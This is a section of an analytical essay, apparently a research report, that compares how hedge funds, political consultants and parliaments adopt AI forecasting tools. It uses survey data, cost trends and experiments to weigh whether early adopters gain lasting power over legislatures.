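The figures for analytical use come from different survey questions. Among fund managers, 46% said their firm uses generative AI for investment research. Among political consultants, 37% named analysing research and news as one of AI's main benefits. About a third of government affairs professionals (33%) use AI to understand the impact of new laws, and 27% of federal policymakers say it informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. Among American adults, 3% wanted a chatbot's suggestions on how to vote.

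Two other entries are approximate. The consultants' 9% covers custom campaign AI, some of which may neither forecast nor simulate voters. The fund managers' 3% covers portfolio optimisation, which is close to using the tools to make decisions, but the figure doesn't show that anyone traded on the results.

### What the 95% and the 88% count

AIMA's 95% is about 142 of 150 respondents. The IPU instead collects one questionnaire from each parliament or chamber. Its full report, published in November 2026, covers 118 chambers in 89 countries (Rey 2026, *Governance, Data, Technology*). If the preliminary 88% held for that sample, about 104 chambers would be using AI.

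Twelve percent of parliaments reported using no AI, which is odd because a single chatbot user could be enough for a parliament to answer yes, and almost every parliament must have one. Some officials who filled in the forms may have counted only official tools.

A parliament could also answer yes, and so be part of the 88%, when only a few individuals there use AI informally and nobody oversees it. The IPU calls this level 0 on its scale of AI maturity. *Transforming Parliaments webinar series* (IPU, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the IPU asked more than 180 webinar participants to place their parliaments on the scale. About a third chose level 0, another third chose level 1 (basic awareness), and the rest chose level 2 (pilot projects).

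A fair comparison with the 95% would require parliaments to report what share of their members and staff use a language model for work. A comparison with the 46% would require them to report whether they use one to research or assess bills. The closest match to the 3% would be the share of committees that use a model's estimates when choosing between versions of a bill. Committee staff and researchers would be the best people to ask because, like many people at a fund, they do a lot of analysis in their jobs.

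In COSAC's survey, 16 of 36 parliaments and chambers (44%) listed research or finding information as a purpose of their AI tools, which roughly matches the 46%. "Finding information" is a broader description than investment research. A few parliaments may also have described plans, since 30 answered this question but only 27 had adopted a tool. But COSAC asked only about officially adopted tools, which leaves out what staff do on their own phones. The share falls to 14% if only the five parliaments that use AI to analyse legislative proposals are counted.

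The evidence neither shows nor rules out that funds are far ahead of parliaments in using these tools for research. Differences between the groups are clearer with newer tools. Sellers of forecasts name hedge funds and government agencies as customers, Republican campaigns have put questions to simulated voters, and 38% of political consultants have at least tried agentic tools. No parliament is known to have bought forecasts, and US Senate staff still couldn't use agentic tools in September 2026.

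### A measurable payoff

Funds may buy forecasts sooner because they can find out quickly whether the forecasts work. Suppose a tool raises the share of correct calls from 50% to 55%. An organisation needs about 780 independent outcomes to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that improvement from luck at the usual 5% significance threshold. A fund that makes ten separate trades a day reaches that number in about four months, while a political consultant who works on ten races every two years would need 156 years.

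This fits the sellers' accounts that hedge funds are their quickest buyers. It doesn't explain why campaigns, which have far fewer than 780 elections to learn from, pay for synthetic respondents. It also doesn't explain why management consultancies use language models heavily, since their clients may never learn whether the advice was right.

Most funds haven't handed their trading over to AI either, even though the payoff is measurable. Funds that used AI to generate trading signals earned more than others before 2017, but they made up only about 2.7% of the hedge funds in the NBER summary's sample in 2023 and managed about $12 billion in 2024. Quantitative funds measure their results as carefully as anyone, yet more than half of the specialists in Bloomberg's survey had not adopted generative AI. A measurable payoff therefore helps explain who tries forecasting systems, but it doesn't explain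 general use well.

### Money, security rules and distrust

Parliaments, political consultants and fund managers have all said what worries them about AI. Their answers bear on three possible causes at once.

| Concern | European parliaments (COSAC) | US political consultants (AAPC) | Fund managers (AIMA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or invented answers | 79% | 66% | 64% |
| Data protection or security | 67% | 52% | 83% |
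| Cost | 48% | 13% | 2% |

The surveys asked different questions. AIMA let managers choose only three risks, which pushes the share choosing minor worries such as cost towards zero, while AAPC asked about challenges that consultants had encountered. Even so, among the three groups, cost is mainly a concern for parliaments.

Officials from 23 parliaments who spoke in Rome also saw a lack of capacity as the main barrier, followed by funding, particularly in smaller and developing countries, according to the IPU. Only a few parliaments had posts dedicated to AI, and in most of the others staff handled it on top of their existing jobs. But most funds don't have an AI specialist either. Just over a quarter of AIMA's respondents had hired one or planned to within a year.

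Money also explains little about individual use. The French assistants had no central AI tool, yet about as many of them used AI every week as American political consultants did. A parliament needs money and staff mainly to connect a model to its own records and to supervise it.

Security rules don't seem to explain the difference in uptake between parliaments and funds, because funds have them too. More than 60% of the firms in AIMA's survey formally restrict how staff use generative AI. Larger managers have more restrictions than small ones but use the tools for a wider range of tasks, so a firm can have strict rules and still use the tools heavily. Most parliaments also let some data leave the building, since Rey reports that 83% of them use cloud services.

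Parliaments have some unusual secrets, such as unpublished committee papers. An AI tool with access to these papers could put their contents into a document for someone else, which would break parliamentary rules. Spain's Senate responded by running AI on its own hardware. It also agreed a contract with a technology partner in advance so that new projects wouldn't have to wait for procurement.

How quickly an institution approves AI tools probably affects uptake more than how strict its rules are. The Democratic National Committee bars ChatGPT and Claude but allows Gemini, and its staff used AI more under that policy. The US Senate first allowed chatbots in 2023 but did not approve them for official data until March 2026. Some of this delay is deliberate. In its new report, the Inter-Parliamentary Union advises parliaments to settle governance first, then data, then technology. Unathi Thosago,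 chief information officer of South Africa's parliament, argued for working on all three at once.

Distrust of AI is common in every group, so it can't explain much of the difference between them, though it does seem to matter within them. Democratic strategist Larry Huynh told Axios that many Democrats use AI, but said, "I don't see the same level of skepticism on the Republican side." Among voters, 21% of those under 35 told Caucus AI they planned to ask chatbots about the 2026 elections, compared with 8% of those over 65.

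Experience may reduce this distrust. A speaker at the IPU's conference in Kuala Lumpur said senior senators had been "very difficult" to convince about AI. According to the IPU, it helped to hold workshops where the senators watched colleagues use it successfully.

### Public reasons and blame

Unlike fund managers, who can buy shares without telling anyone why, legislators have to defend their votes, and a model's probability estimate is a weak defence. In November 2026, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on AI in EU institutions by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. The resolution insists that AI should not replace human political responsibility or lead to purely automated political decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*.

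The same resolution accepts that AI could support lawmaking, including evidence-based policymaking. A duty to give reasons may even favour forecasting systems that list their reasons, because a committee can check and quote them. Most funds also leave the final decision to people. The duty is therefore a good reason not to let a model make the decision, but a weak reason not to consult one.

Parliaments also haven't waited to work out who answers for AI. Rey quotes the IPU's own report as finding that accountability "remains largely unaddressed".

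The evidence for fear of blame is stronger. In a survey of more than 1,500 American adults, 41% said they would be less likely to support a candidate who used AI to write speeches, advertisements or social media posts, and 17% said more likely (Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026)). This gives politicians a reason to hide their use of AI. Fund managers have a reason to advertise theirs, because most of the investors AIMA surveyed favoured managers who spend a meaningful part of their budget on generative AI, and none said it would put them off.

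Voters judged AI-written material while investors judged a budget, so the two questions aren't equivalent. Voters might mind less if a candidate used AI to check whether a housing plan would work. Among people who use AI daily, 43% said they would be more likely to support the candidate, so the penalty could shrink as more people use AI.

Fear of blame also hasn't stopped politicians from using AI. Members of several parliaments read out speeches that a chatbot seems to have written, and campaigns spent heavily on AI-generated advertisements. Fear of blame probably reduces how much AI use parliaments admit to more than it reduces their actual use.

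It may have more effect on the officials who approve tools. *Risk Culture in Public and Private Organizations* (Bozeman and Kingsley, 1998) surveyed public and private sector managers and found less willingness to take risks in organisations with more red tape and closer involvement with elected officials. A parliament's administration almost inevitably works with elected officials.

### Whether size explains more than purpose

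The two American surveys from spring 2026 suggest that political consultants use AI slightly less than officials and legislators do. We would expect the opposite if everyday use depended on whether people work to win votes or to govern.

| Who is compared | Measure | Shares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants at firms with up to 5 staff and with 26 or more | Firm pays for enterprise or custom tools | 14% and 61% | 47 points |
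| The same | Have tried agentic tools | 33% and 49% | 16 points |
| The same | Any advanced use of AI | 53% and 60% | 7 points |
| Democratic and Republican consultants | Daily use | 49% and 64% | 15 points |
| Democratic and Republican policymakers | Daily use | 57% and 69% | 12 points |
| Democratic consultants and policymakers | Daily use | 49% and 57% | 8 points |
| Republican consultants and policymakers | Daily use | 64% and 69% | 5 points |

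The policymakers' lead could be due to chance, since there were only about 96 consultants from each party, but the consultants are unlikely to be far ahead. Penta's sample also includes people in the administration and the agencies, who may use AI more than members of Congress do. Still, daily use differed more by party than by profession.

A firm's size made the most difference to what it bought, and also affected its plans. At the largest consulting firms, 72% of respondents expected to use AI significantly more in the 2026 midterms than in 2024, compared with 44% at the smallest. The gap between the parties was 17 points. Management consultancies can't be compared by size in this way because only the very large ones publish figures.

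The effect of size is more mixed among hedge funds. Small managers were slightly ahead in portfolio optimisation, while large ones used the tools more widely. This fits older research on other technologies. Damanpour's *Organizational Size and Innovation* (1992), a pooled analysis of earlier studies, found that size is more closely linked to implementing an innovation than to initiating one. It also found a stronger link between size and innovation in profit-making organisations than in non-profit ones.

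Senators have larger staffs than House members and put less text that looks AI-written on the record, so larger staffs may mean less visible AI use in Congress.

Size therefore explains more of the differences that surveys have measured so far than purpose does, mainly because the surveys measure subscriptions and official tools. It explains uptake of forecasting systems poorly. A large, well-funded legislature can easily afford an $8 forecast, so if it doesn't buy any, size isn't the reason. Purpose is the likelier explanation for forecasting systems, although the evidence comes mostly from sellers.

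A better test would compare organisations of similar size, such as a fund with 50 analysts and a parliamentary research service with 50 researchers. If the fund's analysts consulted forecasts every week and the researchers never did, size could not easily explain the difference.

### Funds that wait and parliaments that move early

Some optimising actors hold back because of their goals. A quantitative fund with a profitable model and investors who expect to verify it can lose more from an unreliable tool than it gains. The Democratic National Committee's caution is harder to explain this way, because it wants to win elections as much as its opponents do. The Republican senators' campaign committee uses AI to analyse data, find new small donors and make advertisements. The Democrats' caution seems to come more from their attitudes to privacy and jobs than from a different goal.

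A few parliaments have moved early. Kazakhstan's parliament used its own platform, AI-Quryltai, to help prepare a bill on children's digital and information security, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan’s Qurultay and IPU discuss digital transformation and parliamentary cooperation*. The secretary general of the United Arab Emirates' Federal National Council has stressed the importance of AI research and analysis tools in preparing the council's studies and briefings (WAM's *FNC Secretary-General highlights AI applications at World e-Parliament Conference in Brussels* (2026)). Both accounts come from state news agencies, and neither gives usage figures or shows that a model's analysis changed a law.

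Political competition is weak in both Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, and the Emirati council is largely advisory. Kazakhstan's president declared 2026 the Year of Digitalization and Artificial Intelligence, so a member of parliament there may risk more by ignoring AI than by using it. These cases are therefore weak evidence against the idea that fear of blame helps explain differences in uptake.

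Spain's Senate is a better test because it has strong opposition parties. It has invested in AI tools for legal research and plans to list its AI systems on its public transparency portal.

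## Whether early adoption shows who gains power

The claim that hedge funds and campaigns will take power from parliaments by buying forecasts first depends on four assumptions: they adopt the tools before parliaments do, the tools improve their decisions, those better decisions weaken parliaments, and the lead lasts. Any one of these could be false even if the others are true.

Suppose a property developer pays for forecasts of how a city council will vote on its plans. The developer gains lasting power from this only if four conditions hold. It must have the tools before others do, but the councillors' staff may already be using chatbots on their own phones. The forecasts must be better than what the developer hears from its lobbyist. The developer must gain at residents' expense, which it doesn't if it uses the forecasts to drop a tower the council would have rejected anyway and saves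 everyone a hearing. The advantage must also last, which it won't if a residents' group buys the same subscription a month later. If each condition has a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is 24%.

The 70% is invented, and the real chances differ by group. Hedge funds are the only group for which there is evidence that language models improve results, and better managers may explain part of the improvement. On a prediction market, one trader's profit is another's loss, so the third step almost always follows. But if a ministry foresees a border closure and stocks up on medicine, hardly anyone is worse off.

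Profit is also different from power. A fund that foresees a ban on a product can sell its shares in the manufacturer, but only the legislature can pass the ban. Forecasts affect power more directly when a company uses them to choose which legislators to lobby.

### Why a lead could last

Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies how society could handle advanced AI, argued in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that organisations with better AI would understand events more deeply and make better strategic moves. They could then spend their gains on more AI. A billionaire who wants more work done today has to find people with the right skills and persuade them to help, and beyond a certain size an organisation stops becoming more efficient. With AI, more money would buy more copies of the same worker, so wealth and capability could reinforce each other much faster.

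*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds a mathematical reason why a small lead might grow. If one organisation is a year behind another on the same path, and capability doubles every year, the leader is always twice as capable. But if capability doubles in the first year, triples in the second and quadruples in the third, the leader becomes two, then three, then four times as capable as the follower, even though the follower makes the same progress a year later.

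That argument is about countries and companies, and it applies poorly to forecasting because accuracy has a limit. Nobody can do better than being certain and right, so a forecaster who is already close to that has little room to pull further ahead.

Private data could give a longer lead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that companies' advantages in data and computing power reinforce themselves. A fund that has recorded 50,000 forecasts and their outcomes can work out which questions its system gets wrong and correct for that. A parliament that starts next year has no such record. The evidence that larger funds with AI specialists gained most from language models is consistent with this.

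Money could also affect who gains power. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) warns that if forecasting tools keep improving with more computing power, the "rich get richer", because they can afford the best foresight and use it to outmanoeuvre others. There is some evidence for the premise. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate that the cost of running the best available models has risen 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, roughly half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending. OpenAI once spent about $3,000 per task to run a model on a different test, far more than a charity would pay for one forecast.

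A company or interest group with these tools might also act faster than a legislature that has to consult. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that AI's speed and scale let it outcompete democratic deliberation, so public institutions end up reacting to an agenda that others have set. Hadshar similarly worries that checks and balances evolved to work at human speed. If a committee publishes 300 amendments on Monday and votes on Thursday, a company's AI agents could estimate the cost of each one by Tuesday morning. A consumer group with one policy officer might not notice the important one until after the vote.

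But the legislature sets the timetable. Delaying the vote by two weeks would remove most of the company's advantage and would cause the committee little trouble. A fund's rivals can't ask the market to wait, so speed is worth more in trading than in lobbying.

Hadshar's argument is also mainly about future AI. She told Qureshi that if AI systems never advanced beyond their level at the time, she would worry about moderate concentration of power but not the extreme kind. Her more alarming scenarios depend on AI that can do most or all human work, so they give little reason to think that a fund's head start with chatbots in 2025 will determine who has power in 2035.

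The companies that make the models could gain more than any of their customers. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Is AI Good for Democracy?*, point out that these companies profit from a contest whichever side is ahead. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that AI companies could advise governments using internal models that nobody else has, and gradually displace democratic institutions. In both cases, the supplier is the main winner and would not appear in a survey of who adopts first.

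### Why a lead could fade

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on the GPQA Diamond benchmark cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Nobody seems to have measured whether the price of forecasts follows this average trend. If it does, the $8 forecast that Alexander bought in July 2026 would cost about 62 cents a year later.

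Gundlach and colleagues find that the price of a given level of quality falls more slowly, by 5-fold to 10-fold a year. They also find that the best models are getting more expensive to run. A committee satisfied next year with today's quality will therefore pay much less for it, while a fund that always wants the newest and best model will pay more each year. The fund's lead depends on how much better that model is than the cheaper ones. In forecasting the difference may be small, since hobbyists made seven of the ten best bots in Metaculus's spring tournament.

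Prices also fall fastest soon after a new level of performance appears. Roodman and Bye put the initial drop at 66% a quarter, slowing to 32% two years later, and suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for something new. An organisation that waits three months would therefore pay about a third of the original price. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* raises the question of why anyone should adopt a service now if a better and cheaper one is only weeks or months away. A parliament that signs a three-year contract for an early system could end up worse off than one that waits a year. But waiting has a drawback, because staff who have never used such a system will be slower to see when it is wrong.

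Open models, which anyone can download, limit how long a company can keep a capability exclusive. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated in September 2026 that open models were about 4.4 months behind the best closed models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but Epoch AI estimated a similar gap of four months.

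Downloading a model is much easier than running it. In Mozilla's set-up, the leading open model Kimi K3 needs at least 64 specialised chips. On a general index of ability, the best open model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top model, and the best one that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that 73% of large enterprises have adopted closed models and 57% open ones, and attributes the preference for closed models to the work of deploying and managing a model. A small parliament can still run a decent model of its own. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models for a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

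These lags are short compared with the delays inside some institutions. The US Senate took more than two years to go from allowing chatbots to approving them for official data. That is several times as long as the technology took to become available to everyone, so the Senate could have caught up by approving tools faster, without buying anything its rivals couldn't also buy.

Rivals' gains can also cancel out. Schneier and Sanders describe AI in politics as a set of arms races in which any side's advantage will probably be temporary. They cite the US Federal Communications Commission's 2017 consultation on internet rules, in which broadband providers organised millions of fraudulent comments against regulation and a 19-year-old student submitted millions in favour. Neither side gained much credibility, and officials had to deal with all the comments.

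A temporary lead can still have lasting effects. If a company uses a six-month lead to get an exemption into a tax law, the exemption may last for decades. Rivals may have equally good tools by the time the law takes effect, but they would have to persuade the legislature to reopen the law to remove the exemption. A lead in trading stops earning money once rivals catch up, so the same lead could matter more in lobbying than in finance.

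Publishing forecasts is another way to end early adopters' lead. If a newspaper reports a 60% chance that a bill will pass, the public has the same estimate as the lobbyists who paid for it. This works for questions of general interest, but it wouldn't reveal a supermarket's private estimate of what an amendment would cost.

Some writers expect AI to strengthen public reasoning. Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence* compares it with the printing press, which made information easier to get, and argues that AI makes information easier to analyze. *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* predicts that it will help candidates with little money compete against well-funded incumbents.

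Free Systems researchers found that AI models recommended Japan's Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because the models could read plenty of the party's website but very little from established newspapers or other parties. A party could gain from AI by publishing text that models can easily read, without adopting any AI tools itself.

GeekWire's *Does AI bolster or undercut democracy?* observes that pessimists argue about who controls AI and optimists about who can use it, so both could be right. Falling prices and open models mostly reduce the concern about access, but they do less about control because most organisations still rent their models from a few companies that can change them at any time.

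### What earlier technologies suggest

A lead of about fifteen years in an important fundraising tool didn't give American Democrats lasting power. ActBlue, the platform that processes online donations to Democrats, opened in 2004, and WinRed, its Republican counterpart, opened in 2019. Each party won two of the four presidential elections between those dates. ActBlue may well have helped Democrats raise money, and they might have done worse without it. According to Schneier on Security, the gap also made ActBlue a political target for Republicans.

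It can also be hard to tell who is ahead in adoption. For example, ranking the 2016 presidential campaigns by what they said about technology would have placed Trump's too low.

Hedge funds that traded on older forms of machine learning also led for years, but lost their advantage around 2017.

The two leads probably differed in length because the early adopters had accumulated different things. A donation platform has donors' card details, and millions of people are used to giving through it, which a rival can't copy. A trading signal is only information, and it loses its value when others find it. A forecast of whether a bill will pass is more like the trading signal. A lobbying firm's private record of which arguments moved which legislators could be worth more than its forecasts because, like the platform's donor data, it is hard for rivals to copy.

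The printing press is a much looser comparison. Free Systems draws on Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician who credited printing with spreading the knowledge behind modern democracy. By Free Systems' account, it took roughly two centuries to work through the disruption, which included war and propaganda. Nobody could have predicted from the first printers' customer lists who would eventually benefit. Printing was also more decentralised than AI, since a town could own a press and print what it liked.

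Research on newspapers offers better evidence that information can help the public. Snyder and Strömberg, cited by Free Systems, found that where American papers covered a member of Congress more closely, voters knew more about the candidates, voted less by party and got harder-working representatives. Everyone could read that coverage, so an AI tool might not have the same effect if only 8% of adults consulted it before an election.

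### Who gains more from the same tool

Equal access wouldn't guarantee equal benefit, because some people may use the tools better than others. In the most relevant recent experiment, a small pilot reported in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), 78 students and local adults in Berkeley, California, forecast events that people were trading on at Polymarket. They worked in teams of three, some without AI and others with one of four language models, but each person made their own forecast. Ming then sorted the AI users by how they had worked. The forecasting score is the average squared error multiplied by 100, so answering 50% to everything scores 25.

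| Forecaster | People | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the model to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| The four models alone | | 5.5 |
| Polymarket price | | 3.5 |

The 42 AI users had an average error of about 13.6, hardly better than without AI. Some improved a great deal, but those who wanted the AI to confirm a guess did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Most people would have done better by copying the model's answers exactly.

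Intelligence test scores predicted accuracy among people without AI but not among people with it. People who were better at seeing others' perspectives did somewhat better with AI. This suggests that the tool reduced the advantage of scoring well on intelligence tests and made perspective-taking more important. However, the best and worst groups had only nine people each, and Ming grouped people by how they behaved, so the results don't show that teaching someone to reason with a model would make them as accurate as the best group. Ming also writes that this group matched or beat the market, but its 3.8 was slightly worse than the market's 3.5.

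A larger experiment found that AI helped weaker performers most. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem (*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, 2026). Each participant read an email from a fictional boss, studied several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. About half of the participants, chosen at random, could use an assistant built on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model.

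Participants with more education outscored those with less by 0.548 standard deviations without AI and by 0.139 with it. Those with less education gained 1.242 standard deviations from using AI, and those with more gained 0.834. As a result, participants with less education who used AI did much better than those with more education who didn't. Having the tool mattered more than education on this task, which is a reason to worry about legislators' staff who can't use tools that lobbyists can.

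The gap didn't close completely, partly because better-educated participants gave the assistant more detailed instructions and organised the work better. When everyone later answered questions without AI, those who had used it for the task did no worse than the others, although an education gap of 0.2 standard deviations remained among the AI users.

Other studies have found that AI doesn't narrow such gaps. *AI and jobs* (2025) describes an online experiment by Haslberger and colleagues in which ChatGPT left differences between education groups unchanged, and inequality rose slightly on a more ambiguous task. But Cruces and colleagues point out that in that experiment, education made no difference to performance without AI, so there was no education gap to narrow.

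The exceptions that Cruces and colleagues review are harder to dismiss. When researchers gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser, those whose businesses were already doing well gained and those doing badly lost. In a university debating competition, AI helped the stronger debaters more. Like lobbying and campaigning, running a business and debating require people to choose which advice to follow, often while competing with others. In the Argentine task, participants had all the information they needed. AI may therefore narrow gaps in well-defined work and widen them in open-ended work, though a few studies with different models can't establish this.

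An older forecasting experiment found neither pattern. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people to forecast six events. They gave two groups an advanced model, telling it in one group to follow good forecasting practice and in the other to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A control group used a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Both versions of the advanced model improved accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with the control group, and the study found no consistent sign that weaker forecasters gained more. The models are now obsolete, but the study is much larger than Ming's.

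None of these experiments tested a large organisation. A hedge fund can hire the nine people who reason well with a model and let them make the final decisions. A legislature can't select its members for this skill, but it can select its researchers for it, so testing how applicants work with a model might help more than buying a better model.

### Tools for public bodies

Several writers want deliberative bodies to have the same tools as everyone else. Hadshar suggests ensuring that several branches of government, not just the executive, have access to the best AI systems. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes giving AI forecasts to leaders at all levels and testing the systems in many fields so that the public can see their track record.

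Forethought describes two possible tools of this kind. A forecasting service would turn a vague question into precise ones, which Alexander had to do by hand, and explain how the answers might differ from what the user had in mind. A scenario tool would simulate a situation hundreds of times, with language models playing the main actors and another model acting as referee, then report which outcomes were common and which choices affected them. Forethought thinks basic versions are already possible but says scenario tools are much harder to check. Nobody will know until 2030 whether a scenario set in that year was informative, and a bias in the referee would affect every run.

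A public forecasting service for bills would be cheap. Massachusetts legislators file more than 6,000 bills in each two-year session. At the $8 per forecast that Alexander paid, three forecasts for each bill would cost about $144,000 per session, or $72,000 a year. Staff time to write good questions and check the answers would probably cost more than the forecasts.

Who benefited would depend on which questions were forecast. A free forecast of whether a bill will pass would mainly help lobbyists, who could stop working on bills that are likely to fail. A forecast of how the bill would affect rents or waiting times would help people who have to decide whether to support it.

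There is now some evidence that AI can make the second kind of forecast. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tested AI on 3,068 estimated effects of economic interventions from 39 papers. Such studies estimate what would have happened without the intervention, which a legislature can rarely find out after passing a law. The AI forecasts were substantially better than predicting no effect or the average effect from other papers. Their uncertainty ranges were also about right and were wider for effects that were harder to predict, so a committee could see which forecasts to trust less. However, both baselines are simple, and a policy that worked in a study may work differently as a national law.

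No legislature is known to have made better decisions because of such a service. The closest example of success in these proposals is a member of Congress who told Free Systems that Claude was invaluable for outlining legislation, which is mostly drafting. Free Systems also ran an experiment in which AI agents governed themselves. Their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 while they achieved almost nothing. Procedure could similarly expand in deliberative bodies that hand more of it to AI.

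Politicians may also ignore good forecasts. Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that governments already adopt policies that no honest expert supports, and he doubts that adding an AI expert would change this. He is more hopeful about the long run, if AI systems make enough good predictions for people to get used to relying on them. Forethought adds that someone inside an organisation has to risk their reputation to get such a tool adopted, which is harder where officials fear blame.

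*Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* argues that forecasting and scenario tools could be useful even if only influential elites adopted them, and that tools for investigating public records could help journalists in the same way. It deliberately makes the optimistic case, but concedes that the same tools could help people who want to seize power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor wide access to AI is automatically safe, because the consequences depend on whether people can contest decisions and hold decision-makers to account. For example, a forecasting tool could strengthen a committee's chair against the other members if only the chair saw the forecasts.

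A single public service could also lead many people to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI-assisted forecasting as a new kind of social influence, because many people can privately consult one authoritative source. Schoenegger and colleagues tested for this and found no consistent evidence that AI help made the crowd's combined forecast worse, but their participants answered only six questions. A legislature could reduce the risk by using models from several companies and publishing where they disagree. Schneier on Security reports that people working for the governments of Singapore, Japan, Sweden and Switzerland are building public alternatives to the big companies' models. Including one of these would also make the service harder for any single supplier to change or withdraw.
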